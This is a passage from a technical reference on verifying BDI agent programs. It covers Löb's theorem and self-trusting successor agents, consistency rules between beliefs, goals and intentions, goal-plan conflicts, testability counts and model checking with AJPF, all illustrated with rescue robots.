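A similar limit applies to an agent that relies on proofs. Let Prov p mean that a given proof system, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, has a proof of p. One would like the system to prove Prov p ⇒ p, "if I can prove p, then p is true". By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, it can do so only for those p that it can prove anyway. The argument uses a sentence c that is equivalent to "if c is provable, then p":

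1. Suppose the system had a proof of c. It could verify that proof, and so also prove Prov c. Together, c and Prov c yield p. The system can follow this reasoning about itself, so it proves Prov c ⇒ Prov p.
2. If it also proves Prov p ⇒ p, it can combine the two into Prov c ⇒ p.
3. But Prov c ⇒ p is equivalent to c, so the system has now proved c. It can therefore prove Prov c, and from that p.

A system that proved Prov p ⇒ p for every p would prove every p, including 0 = 1. When p is "0 = 1", the formula means that the system is consistent. Gödel's earlier result is therefore a special case: no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

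An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that some sentence is *not* provable is also a proof of consistency. John McCarthy applied this to introspection in a short note, *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (1981). If a consistent agent believes everything that follows from its premises, and those premises include arithmetic, it cannot prove of any sentence that it doesn't believe that sentence. The searcher can still evaluate the guard `~B human(Here)`, because it only checks whether an entry is in a finite store, not what anyone could derive from the entries.

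### Whether to trust a successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. Suppose a rescue robot can replace its own program, but takes an action only after proving that the action serves its goal. It is considering a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. Before installing that program, the robot has to prove that installing it serves the goal.

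It could predict everything the new program would do and check each action, but then the program could do nothing that the robot hadn't already worked out. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where much of this research took place, calls this observation the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The robot has to argue more abstractly:

1. The successor will lift the rubble only if it has proved that lifting serves the goal.
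2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So if the successor lifts the rubble, lifting serves the goal.

The second step is Prov p ⇒ p, because the successor has the same proof system. By Löb's theorem, the robot can prove this step for lifting only if it can already prove that lifting serves the goal. If it could prove the step for all actions, it would also prove the false claim that driving off a ledge serves the goal. The robot therefore can't approve even an exact copy of itself by this argument. This problem became known as the Löbian obstacle.

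An agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The sixth agent uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor. The number of replacements is therefore fixed at the start, and each successor has a weaker proof system than its predecessor, even though it was meant to be an improvement.

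Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, worked on a way to stop this decline. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that decides on replacements. In their construction, each rung of the ladder corresponds to the assumption that a further, larger infinite set of a certain kind exists. They require every new version to come with a proof of the same statement:

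for every number t, if t such sets exist, one inside the next, then this version and its successors stay safe through t updates.

Proving that the current version stays safe through t + 1 updates requires knowing that the next version will stay safe through t. Inferring that a statement is true because it has been proved uses up one set, but the next version also has one fewer update to cover, so every version can meet the same requirement as the last. The method requires assuming that enough of these sets exist for every t. This assumption goes well beyond the usual axioms of mathematics, and the system cannot prove it for itself. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the method in a theorem prover but left its use in an actual self-modifying system to future work.

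A second difficulty is that an agent that always trusts its successor may put off its goal forever, because each successor can also leave the job to the next. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an online discussion of open problems, later constructions avoid both this and the Löbian obstacle, but an agent's trust in its own reasoning is still a problem.

A more modest approach is to require less trust. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent has to approve particular conclusions but need not affirm in advance that every judgement the second might make is correct. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar describe, can replace its whole proof checker if it receives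 a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. This shows only that the new checker is no worse than the old, but Löb's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of that kind.

### Trust in terms of probability

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a survey of the problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Probabilities are the obvious alternative, but according to MIRI, many of the same obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics.

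The most developed reply is the logical inductor, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines by analogy with a stock market. Each day, a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences while a theorem prover gradually proves or disproves some of them. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists.

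Self-reference does not lead to contradiction here, because the reasoner can give a sentence an intermediate probability instead of fully believing or rejecting it. For example, each day could have its own sentence, which is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 50% that day. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which traders bet on these sentences. Traders could profit by buying if the prices kept falling well below 50%, or by selling if they stayed well above it, because the sentences would be true in the first case and false in the second. The prices therefore approach 50%.

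*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account of the same work, contains a theorem on self-trust. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that its future self will give a sentence a probability above p, it already gives that sentence a probability of at least about p. For example, if it learns that tomorrow it will be more than 90% sure that the result of a calculation is even, it can be about 90% sure today without doing the calculation. An agent that relied on proofs could not draw the corresponding conclusion about its own future proofs.

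The theorem gives the rescue robot much less than it needs. The error shrinks to zero only in the limit, and the theorem doesn't give a day by which it will be small. The theorem covers the later beliefs of the same reasoner, not those of a successor with a different program. It also doesn't determine which actions to take. Garrabrant and colleagues concede, too, that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A programmer can look up the event behind each of the searcher's beliefs, whereas a logical inductor's probabilities come from the combined trades of many strategies.

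*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that revises its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator might trust itself in the sense that it changes its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, since later arguments can overturn any estimate. The paper calls this kind of self-trust plausible but does not give an algorithm that achieves it.

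### Checking an agent from outside

An outside checker also faces limits. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. For example, an agent could run any program P and then, if P finishes, do something forbidden. A perfect checker for forbidden actions would therefore also determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

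Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right about every program. A checker can still be always right if it sometimes gives no answer, or if it accepts only programs of a restricted kind. The searcher's program is restricted to a fixed plan library and beliefs about nine squares. Even if it stored four independent yes-or-no beliefs about each square, there would be 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion, and its plans lead to only a small fraction of them. As long as its list of pending intentions is also bounded, a model checker can go through every state it can reach. Gwendolen does not guarantee that an agent has finitely many states. An agent that kept adding higher numbers to its belief base would have infinitely many.

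The other theorems don't apply to this arrangement either. Montague's and Thomason's arguments apply only to an agent that can form sentences about its own sentences, and the searcher's guards can only test particular beliefs and goals. Löb's theorem concerns a system that asserts that its own proofs are sound, whereas the model checker proves things about the robot. People still have to trust the checker, but they can base that trust on testing or on a proof in a stronger system.

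Checking an agent's plan library works when someone has written down the agent's options. MIRI contrasts a military drone, which existing techniques could verify against certain rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run an entire war and invent strategies nobody expects. Checking the general's plan library would reveal little, because most of its decisions would come from reasoning it hadn't yet done.

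*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes placing a small trusted checker, the "gate", between a self-modifying program and its modifications. A person, a search procedure or a language model may propose any change, but must supply a proof that it meets a stated policy. In Amin's demonstration, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the policy allows changes that add to its behaviour without altering what it already does. The gate accepts a change that makes the formerly meaningless expression (2 3 4) evaluate to 24, while (+ 1 2) remains 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A related program, *climber*, can make its logic stronger by adopting new axioms, whereas the rescue robot's successors had to use weaker logics, but an outer system must certify each axiom as sound. Amin also lets the system change the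 gate's policy through another gate one level up, and lists the theory of such repeated steps as an open question.

An agent like the searcher can still perform several self-checks. It can look up whether it holds a particular belief or goal. It can check another program's proof line by line, without assuming that the program is always right. It could even run an onboard model checker on a copy of its own plan library, for instance before accepting a new plan. A positive result would apply to the plans only under the checker's assumptions about the robot's surroundings, and people would have to establish the checker's reliability separately.

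## Consistency rules between beliefs, goals, intentions and actions

"The agent's actions match its declared goals" is too vague to check because it can mean at least four things. Researchers have written formulas for all of them but have no common list, so the grouping and names below are specific to this reference. The formulas use two new symbols, ∧ for "and" and p U q for "p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does".

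| Sense | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The agent's goals can hold together, given its beliefs | (G f ∧ G g) ⇒ ¬B □¬(f ∧ g) |
| Warrant | Each action belongs to a plan for a current goal | A a ⇒ I f, for some f whose chosen plan contains a |
| Follow-through | The agent pursues each goal, achieves it or drops it for an allowed reason | G f ⇒ ◇(I f ∨ B f ∨ R), and G f ⇒ (G f U (B f ∨ R)) |
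| Success | The goal comes true | G f ⇒ ◇f |

R stands for an allowed reason to drop the goal, such as the belief that it has become impossible.

A lifter with the goals `at(0,0)` and `at(1,2)` violates compatibility, because it believes it can be in only one square at a time. It could still visit the squares in turn, so a programmer might use a weaker rule that requires only that each goal be achievable at some time.

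The lifter's intention to free the human warrants its work on the rubble: Aₗ lift(rubble) ⇒ Iₗ free(human). Strictly speaking, the searcher's message to the lifter has no warrant, because it is a reaction to the belief `found`. The programmer could add a goal of informing the lifter, or relax the rule to allow reactions to beliefs.

The follow-through rule has two formulas because an agent can neglect a goal without dropping it. A searcher breaks the rule if it deletes the goal `leave` when four squares are unchecked and nobody has been found. It also breaks the rule if it keeps `leave` in its goal base forever but never chooses a plan for it.

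The searcher with the dead sensor satisfies every rule except success. It has only one goal, all its moves belong to plans for that goal, and it keeps the goal until it falsely believes it has met it. Success is also possible without follow-through. For example, the lifter might drop its goal for no reason, and an aftershock might then free the human. A program can check warrant and follow-through from the agent's own records, but success also depends on the rubble, the motors and the sensors.

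### Beliefs, goals and intentions as nested worlds

The logic that Rao and Georgeff published in 1991 connects an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions by relating the possible worlds that represent each of them. Each world is a tree, with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent could do different things. Separate trees represent what the agent doesn't know, and branches within a tree represent what it can choose. In a decision tree, these correspond to chance nodes and decision nodes. The branches also record whether an action succeeded or failed, since a failed bank robbery leaves the world in a different state from a successful one or no attempt at all.

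A statement about the future is *optional* if it holds on at least one branch from the present moment, and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them. Suppose the lifter knows where the human is but not whether the rubble is light or heavy. It then considers two trees possible, one for light rubble and one for heavy. In each, it can stay where it is or drive to the human by either of two routes. Removing the branches on which it stays put gives the trees that represent its goals. Removing the route it has decided against as well gives the trees that represent its intentions.

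Rao and Georgeff require every belief tree to have at least one such pruned copy among the goal trees, and every goal tree to have one among the intention trees. An agent has a goal only if the goal holds in all its goal trees, and an intention only if the intention holds in all its intention trees. If no branch of the "heavy" tree led to the human's rescue, its pruned copy would contain no such branch either, so the lifter could not have the goal of a rescue. The agent therefore adopts a goal only if it believes it can achieve the goal whichever belief tree turns out to be correct.

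These are the main axioms, apart from those on self-belief, which an earlier section covered. "Does a" means that the agent performs action a next, successfully or not.

- G(optional ◇f) ⇒ B(optional ◇f): the agent believes that its goals are achievable.
- I(optional ◇f) ⇒ G(optional ◇f): the agent intends only what it has as a goal.
- I(does a) ⇒ does a: the agent attempts any single action it intends to do next.
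- I f ⇒ inevitable ◇¬I f: the agent eventually gives up every intention.

The axiom about attempts does not guarantee the result, which depends on the environment. It also allows the agent to do things it does not intend, so it does not guarantee warrant. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, consider the axiom rather strict, because an agent may have good reason to postpone an intended action. For instance, Gwendolen's turn-taking delays one intended action while another runs.

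The last axiom rules out endless procrastination by requiring that every intention eventually end, whether or not it succeeds. Taken literally, this also applies to intentions to keep something going, such as leaving the warning lights on. Where this matters, Rao and Georgeff suggest restricting the axiom to intended actions.

### The dentist

Someone who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that fillings always hurt, doesn't thereby intend to be in pain. A logic of intention should distinguish intended outcomes from expected side effects. Otherwise the rules of warrant and follow-through would apply to side effects too, and the patient would have to pursue pain and could count a painless filling as a partial failure.

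In Rao and Georgeff's logic, every belief tree has a corresponding goal tree, but a goal tree need not correspond to any belief tree. A patient who believes that having a tooth filled will hurt can therefore have an extra goal tree in which the filling is painless. Only what occurs in all the goal trees is a goal, so the filling is a goal and the pain is not. Similarly, an extra intention tree without pain keeps the pain from being intended. The patient can still use the belief that it will hurt in planning, for instance by bringing a painkiller.

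This solution represents the patient's goals partly by a world the patient considers impossible. It also works only for side effects that the agent believes will follow, not for those that follow by logic alone. Goals and intentions in this system are closed under logical consequence, so the patient would intend the pain if the filling logically entailed it. For the same reason, the agent intends every logical truth.

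Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had taken a different approach, in which intention is not a basic notion. As Meyer and colleagues restate it in slightly simplified form, the definition has three stages:

1. An agent has f as an *achievement goal* if it prefers that f be true at some time and believes that f is false now.
2. The goal is *persistent* if the agent will keep it until it believes that f is true or that f will never be true.
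3. The agent *intends* f if it has f as a persistent goal and believes that it will bring f about by an action of its own.

Meyer and colleagues find this reduction surprising, because Cohen and Levesque were formalising the theory of Bratman, who had argued that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. The searcher robot sends its message so that the lifter will free the human, but the definition oddly implies that the searcher can't intend the rescue, because the lifter will perform the decisive action. Sadek and Bretier proposed a weaker final stage for such cooperation, in which the agent only has to want to do something that leads to f later, perhaps through somebody else.

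In Cohen and Levesque's model, each world has a single future, and the agent selects its preferred worlds from those it considers possible. It therefore prefers everything it believes, including that the sun will rise. If a dental patient prefers a future with a filling and believes that fillings hurt, every future the patient prefers contains pain. Since the patient isn't in pain yet, pain becomes an achievement goal. It also becomes a persistent goal, unless the patient might some day stop believing that fillings hurt and so lose the goal without having achieved it or found it impossible. Rao and Georgeff object that this exception doesn't cover a patient who will always hold the belief.

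*Heterogeneous BDI Agents I* (Fasli, 2001) compares constraints between beliefs, desires and intentions using nine principles known as the asymmetry thesis, which go back to Bratman. Three of them forbid contradictions between attitudes, such as intending something while believing it impossible. The other six, one for each ordered pair of belief, desire and intention, require that an agent be able to have the first attitude towards a proposition f without having the second. In the table, "belief" in f means believing that f is achievable at some time.

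| Constraint | What forces what | Must the agent intend believed side effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong realism (Rao and Georgeff) | Intention forces desire, and desire forces belief | No |
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | Belief forces desire, and desire forces intention | Yes |
| Weak realism | Nothing; the attitudes only must not contradict each other | No |

All three constraints rule out the contradictions, but only weak realism satisfies all nine principles. That doesn't make it the best choice for every machine. Fasli argues that an air traffic controller should be strictly cautious, whereas an agent that trades on a stock exchange has to take risks and intend things it isn't sure it can achieve. Fasli proposes four further constraints for such "bold" agents. The most successful one violates only one principle, because it still requires the agent to desire whatever it intends, but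 it doesn't require the agent to intend the side effects of what it intends. A rescue robot should attempt a rescue that may fail, but strong realism forbids this.

### How long an agent should keep an intention

Whether an agent counts as following through depends on which reasons for dropping a goal are allowed. Meyer and colleagues attribute three to Bratman: the agent has achieved the intention, believes it can't, or has abandoned a larger intention that this one served. Cohen and Levesque's original definition allowed other reasons through an unspecified extra condition. For example, a student who has forgotten the key to the dormitory plans to climb the wall, but another student comes home and opens the door. The first student hasn't climbed the wall and still could, but no longer has a reason to.

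Rao and Georgeff distinguish three strategies. If I f is short for the intention that f inevitably come true, the agent must satisfy one of these formulas on every branch once it has that intention:

- Blind commitment: I f U B f
- Single-minded commitment: I f U (B f ∨ ¬B(optional ◇f))
- Open-minded commitment: I f U (B f ∨ ¬G(optional ◇f))

Suppose the lifter's arm breaks. A blindly committed lifter continues to intend to free the human until it believes the human is free. A single-minded lifter may give up once it no longer believes it can succeed. An open-minded lifter may give up when freeing the human is no longer its goal, for example because a human crew has taken over. Rao and Georgeff also suggest mixing the strategies, so that an agent can change its ends freely but sticks to the means it has chosen for them.

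Small differences in the formulas affect when an agent may give up. A single-minded agent may drop its intention as soon as it *lacks* the belief that success is possible. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the agent must believe that success is *impossible* before it gives up. A lifter that has lost contact with its arm and doesn't know whether the arm works could give up under the first rule but not under the second. The second rule is surely better for a rescue robot.

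A blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. Blind commitment means, by definition, that the agent either keeps the intention for ever or comes to believe that f is true. The axiom against procrastination rules out keeping the intention for ever.

The proof does not depend on the agent's actions. A lifter that did nothing would satisfy the theorem if it eventually came to believe, falsely, that it had succeeded, and Rao and Georgeff concede that their result holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. To conclude that the agent actually succeeds, they add the axiom that all its beliefs are true. A more useful theorem covers a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions. If the agent believed that f would still be achievable after an action, it must also believe this once it has acted. Such an agent will come to believe f, and will achieve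 it if its beliefs are true. Rao and Georgeff consider this condition on the agent's beliefs reasonable in a world without surprises, but an earthquake zone is not such a world.

An agent can also drop an intention too early because it is confident that it will succeed. In a puzzle by Drew McDermott, an agent intends to rescue a girl called Little Nell from danger. Because it trusts its plan, it infers that she will be safe, concludes that it has nothing left to do, and drops the intention. This inference is hard to block if each world has only one future. With branching futures, the agent believes that Nell is safe on the branches where it carries out its plan and perhaps not on the others, so it has a reason to continue. The Gwendolen programming language avoids the problem more simply, by testing whether the agent believes it has already achieved its goal, without predicting whether it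 will.

### Rules that programs obey

The lifter's memory contains no trees of possible futures, so a theorem about such trees doesn't apply to the lifter until someone specifies which of its data count as a belief, a goal or an intention. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of a concrete model of computation, and considers this essential for expressing properties of real systems. The first section's definitions of B, G and I over an agent's data meet this requirement.

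Grounding can change which axioms hold. In Gwendolen, I f ⇒ G f is true by definition, but the axiom that an agent believes its goals to be achievable does not hold. The reasoning cycle never checks whether a goal is achievable, so a lifter could have both the belief `unreachable(human)` and the goal `free(human)`. It would behave sensibly only if its programmer had written guards that test for that belief.

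Bordini and Moreira (2004) carried out this kind of test systematically in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*. They defined belief, desire and intention for AgentSpeak from its operational semantics, the rules that determine how an agent's state changes. They then established which of the nine principles of the asymmetry thesis the language satisfies. Such proofs are useful because any principle that follows from the language's rules holds for every program written in it. Programmers have to enforce any other principle themselves if they want it.

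The language GOAL enforces one rule directly. According to de Boer and colleagues, an agent's beliefs must be consistent with each other, each of its goals must be free of contradiction, and none of its goals may follow from its beliefs:

B f ⇒ ¬G f

Cohen and Levesque's agent, by contrast, prefers everything it believes. The two formulas only seem to conflict, because a preference describes the futures the agent has selected, while a goal in GOAL is something still to be done. GOAL's rule that a goal must still be undone suits goals of bringing something about, but not goals of keeping something as it is. For example, a robot that should keep its warning lights on could adopt that goal only after they had gone out.

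GOAL maintains the rule automatically. Whenever an action changes the agent's beliefs, the language deletes all goals that follow from the new beliefs. This amounts to blind commitment, which the programmer can override with a `drop` command. A single false belief is therefore enough to delete a goal. If the lifter wrongly recorded that the human was free, GOAL would delete the goal, and someone who read only the goal base would find no sign that the human still needed freeing.

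A GOAL agent's goals don't have to be compatible with each other. The agent may have the goals of being at home and of being at the movies, and even the goals f and ¬f, because it might achieve them at different times. The language doesn't combine the home and movies goals into a single goal of being in both places at once. When the agent adopts a new goal, it checks that the goal is not self-contradictory and that it doesn't already believe the goal is achieved, but it doesn't compare the goal with its other goals.

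GOAL also lets programmers state the reason for an action. In de Boer and colleagues' example, an agent buys books online for its user. Roughly paraphrased, one of its rules is that if the agent believes a book is in the cart and has the goal of having bought it, the agent pays for the cart. The second condition records the purpose of the action, though the language doesn't check that the action helps achieve it.

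Even a correct condition can be too coarse. Suppose the agent has put two books in the cart and the user then cancels one. The agent still has the goal of buying the other, so the rule applies and the agent pays for both. The user gets an unwanted book even though the payment belongs to a current goal.

For follow-through, de Boer and colleagues rely on the assumption that the agent is fair, meaning it considers each of its rules again and again. Otherwise, an agent with two goals could work on one forever. Fairness doesn't help with a rule that is inapplicable whenever the agent considers it, and it sets no deadline.

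### Conflicts between plans for compatible goals

Two goals can be compatible even though the plans for them interfere. Suppose the lifter's battery is low and it has the goals `free(human)` and `charged`. The human can be free and the lifter charged at the same time. But the human is in (1,2) and the charger is in (0,0), so the lifter might leave the human to go and charge before it has lifted the rubble.

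*Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, by Morreale, Bonura and colleagues, describes a framework in which the developer lists the pairs of goals that are inconsistent, meaning that the success of one implies the failure of the other. The developer may also state which of the two the agent prefers. Before a desire becomes an intention, the agent checks that it believes the goal is possible and that the goal is consistent with those it is already pursuing. If the new goal conflicts with an existing one, the agent adopts it only if it prefers it, and drops the old one. The program can infer some conflicts from the form of the goals, such as the conflict between achieving f and achieving ¬f.

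This method doesn't fit the lifter's problem. By Morreale and colleagues' definition, `free(human)` and `charged` are not inconsistent, so the agent would adopt both goals and could still run the plans for them in a harmful order. If the developer declared them inconsistent anyway, the lifter would have to abandon one of the goals, even though it could have achieved both, one after the other.

John Thangarajah, Lin Padgham and Michael Winikoff developed a method that derives such conflicts from the effects of the plans. It starts from a *goal-plan tree*, which has the goal at the top, the alternative plans for it below, and each plan's actions and subgoals below that plan. Each subgoal has its own plans. To achieve a goal, the agent needs to complete only one of its plans, but it must complete every step of that plan. For each action, the programmer states what must be true beforehand and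 what the action changes.

A program then summarises these conditions and effects from the bottom up. An effect of a goal is *definite* if every alternative plan produces it, and *potential* if only some do. The agent can compare the summaries for two goals to tell whether pursuing one might destroy something the other needs.

For the lifter, the tree for `free(human)` has one plan:

- drive to (1,2);
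- lift the rubble, which requires being at (1,2).

The tree for `charged` has two plans. The lifter can drive to (0,0), where it must be to dock, or switch to a spare battery where it stands. Both plans charge the lifter, so that effect is definite. Leaving (1,2) is only a potential effect of `charged`, since switching batteries doesn't require it. The comparison therefore reports a potential conflict over the lifter's position.

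If the lifter chooses the docking plan, it has two plans of two steps each. The steps within a plan must stay in order, which leaves six ways to interleave them:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive to human, lift, drive to charger, dock | Both goals achieved |
| Drive to charger, dock, drive to human, lift | Both goals achieved |
| Drive to human, drive to charger, lift, dock | Lifts in the wrong square |
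| Drive to human, drive to charger, dock, lift | Lifts in the wrong square |
| Drive to charger, drive to human, dock, lift | Docks in the wrong square |
| Drive to charger, drive to human, lift, dock | Docks in the wrong square |

Only two of the six orders work. An agent that strictly alternated between its intentions would produce an order that fails, whichever goal it started with. With the spare battery, all three possible orders work.

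The agent can avoid the conflict by choosing the spare battery. If there isn't one, it can protect the condition at risk. After driving to (1,2), it blocks every step that would move it away until it has lifted the rubble. It does the same at the charger until it has docked. This eliminates all four bad orders. It is similar in effect to Gwendolen's lock, except that the agent finds the danger itself by comparing the trees.

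If a siren signals the lifter to leave the building, protecting its position would keep it there until it had finished lifting, so urgent goals need a way to override this protection. The method can also find only the conflicts that follow from the stated effects. If the programmer forgot to state that driving drains the battery, the comparison would not reveal that the lifter might reach the human with no power left to lift.

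### Changing intentions when circumstances change

An agent that avoids harmful orderings must still decide which goals to keep when it can't achieve them all, and which of several workable orderings is best. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on these questions, adopts a definition of rationality by Grant and colleagues. Under this definition, a rational agent has a consistent picture of its environment and intentions that are consistent with each other, compatible with that picture and optimal.

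Leask illustrates the problem with a rover that collects rock samples on Mars. The rover spots an interesting new rock and has to work out whether it can carry this one too or should give up another for it. The rock turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder, so the rover should abandon its intention to collect it. Later its wheels slip and a sample falls into the collection bin by accident. The rover should then drop its intention to deposit that sample, even though it never carried out its plan for doing so. Another sample has fallen to the ground, and the rover should persist and pick it up if it can. An agent that dropped a goal whenever a plan failed would wrongly leave this sample behind, and one that insisted on completing its plans would keep trying to deposit the sample already in the bin.

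Leask describes two kinds of earlier work. Logical theories define rational revision, but most are too demanding to compute. Agent languages have practical rules for failed plans and conflicting goals, but don't check whether the resulting set of intentions is the best available. GROVE, Leask's own model, starts from goal-plan trees. It derives the possible sequences of steps for each goal, interleaves them, discards the interleavings the agent could not execute, and commits to the most preferred of the rest. For the lifter with the low battery, it would discard the four bad orders and choose between the two good ones by preference, for example by putting the human first.

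Two plans of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and three such plans in about 5.6 trillion. Leask therefore also defines a bounded version that examines only a sample of the possible executions, and states conditions under which it still commits to a rational execution. A real robot would need the bounded version, so the reliability of its choice would depend on the sample.

In Leask's account, optimality also means that an agent should abandon an intention, even after making progress on it, if it prefers an incompatible alternative. The lifter could then rightly leave a human it still believes it can free, because it prefers to save two others. Under Bratman's reasons for dropping an intention, a checker could look for a belief that the goal was achieved or impossible, or for a larger intention that the agent had dropped. Under Leask's account, the checker would also need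 to know the agent's preferences and the alternatives it compared at the time.

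## Checking every possible run of an agent program

The rules in the previous section cover everything an agent might do, but a test shows only what it did in one run. Testing every possible run is feasible only for very small programs, and BDI programs soon have too many runs. In model checking, a program instead searches all possible runs for one that breaks a stated property. Researchers have checked the searcher and lifter robots this way. The results concern what the robots believe and decide, and any conclusion about the person under the rubble requires further assumptions.

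### Why testing falls short

An agent's behavior depends on its history. A plan that works when the agent has just started may go wrong after another plan has failed halfway through. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) therefore measures how hard a BDI program is to test by the number of paths through it. A path is a complete sequence of actions and a record of which ones failed.

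They calculate this number for goal-plan trees of a regular shape. The tree has d levels of goals, and each goal has j applicable plans. A plan at the lowest level consists of one action. A plan higher up has k subgoals, with an action before the first and after each. If no action ever fails, the agent chooses one of the j plans and then has to achieve all k subgoals, so the number of ways to achieve the top goal is

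S(1) = j

S(d) = j × S(d − 1)ᵏ

If each goal has two plans and each plan has two subgoals, there are 2 ways to achieve the top-level goal with one level of goals, 8 with two levels and 128 with three.

When a plan fails, many BDI platforms try another applicable plan for the same goal. Suppose a goal has two plans with one action each, a and b. Without this failure handling there are four paths, because the agent chooses a or b and the action succeeds or fails. With failure handling there are six: a succeeds, b succeeds, a fails and then b succeeds, b fails and then a succeeds, or both fail in either order. The difference grows with each level of goals. A tree with two levels has 34 paths without failure handling and 2,946 with it, and a tree with three levels has 742 and about 24.5 trillion.

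Failure handling makes agents hard to test, but it also makes them reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield consider a tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and four levels of goals, in which each action has a 5% chance of failing. Without failure handling, the agent fails to achieve its top goal 98% of the time. With failure handling, it fails less than 1% of the time.

Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, applied a weaker standard called branch coverage. A set of tests meets this standard if it takes every branch of the program at least once, whatever the combination. The results are much milder:

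| Plans per goal | Subgoals per plan | Levels of goals | Actions in the program | Paths without failure handling | Paths with failure handling | Tests for branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 742 | 2.45 × 10¹³ | 141 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 7.9 million | 3.58 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 7.6 trillion | 9.05 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 52 billion | 1.10 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 |

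Ten thousand automated tests are feasible, but testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum, and it can miss faults that depend on earlier events. The robot that heard a siren and then lifted rubble in the wrong square had such a fault, since each of its intentions worked when run alone. The path counts leave out runs with this kind of fault, because they cover only agents that pursue one goal at a time.

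Winikoff also compared BDI programs with conventional ones. A conventional program with 62 statements and no exception handlers (code that runs when something goes wrong) needs at most 62 tests for branch coverage. If 1% of the statements are exception handlers, it may need 122, still fewer than the 141 for a BDI program of the same size. The BDI program with 776 actions, however, needs 1,585 tests, while the conventional program needs up to 6,940. BDI programs are therefore usually, but not always, harder to test by this standard.

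### How the checker searches

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe a checker called AJPF, short for Agent Java PathFinder. Most model checkers work on a simplified description of a program, which may differ from the program itself. AJPF runs the actual agent program, in five steps:

1. **Load the agent.** AJPF puts the searcher's beliefs, plans and initial goals into Java data structures. An interpreter for Gwendolen, also written in Java, runs the reasoning cycle on them.
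2. **Supply an environment.** The user writes a Java program that stands in for the world. Whenever the searcher polls its sensors, this program chooses at random whether the searcher sees a human.
3. **Turn the property into an automaton.** AJPF negates the property and builds a small machine, a Büchi automaton, that recognises runs on which the negation is true. The automaton changes state as it follows a run, and accepts the run if it passes through a marked state infinitely often.
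4. **Search.** AJPF runs on Java PathFinder, a special version of the software that executes Java programs. At each random choice it saves the current state, follows one option, and later comes back to try the other. After each full reasoning cycle, AJPF compares the property with the agent's data and moves the automaton on. If it has seen the same combination of program state and automaton state before, it goes back to the last choice with an untried option.
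5. **Report.** If the automaton accepts a run, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. If the search ends without one, the property holds on every run in that environment.

How a run can break the property depends on the kind of property. Suppose the searcher must never believe without a good reason that it may leave. A single moment of such belief breaks the rule, and the automaton then enters its marked state and stays there. A property with ◇ might instead require the searcher to believe at some time that it may leave. No single moment can show that it never will. But a program with finitely many states that runs for ever must revisit a state, so the checker looks for a loop, such as an endless tour of the grid, in which the belief never appears.

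To find loops, AJPF has to detect when two states are the same. If the interpreter kept a count of its cycles, no state would ever recur, and the search might never end. The designers therefore mark such data as irrelevant so that the checker ignores it when comparing states.

Running the real program removes the risk that a translation is wrong, but the result still depends on the interpreter. Dennis and colleagues built one for GOAL that differs in some details from the language's published semantics. They believe the two are equivalent but have not proved it. The problem is smaller for Gwendolen, as long as the robot runs on the same interpreter that the checker used.

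### What the checker looks up

Properties in AJPF follow this grammar, in which f is a simple statement without variables, such as `human(0,1)`:

φ ::= B f | G f | I f | A f | P f | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ U φ | φ R φ

Each B, G, I and A also names an agent. P is new here and refers to the environment. The checker decides whether these basic formulas are true by looking at particular data:

| Formula | What makes it true | Where the checker looks |
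|---|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs | Belief base and belief rules |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals | Goal events in the agent's intentions |
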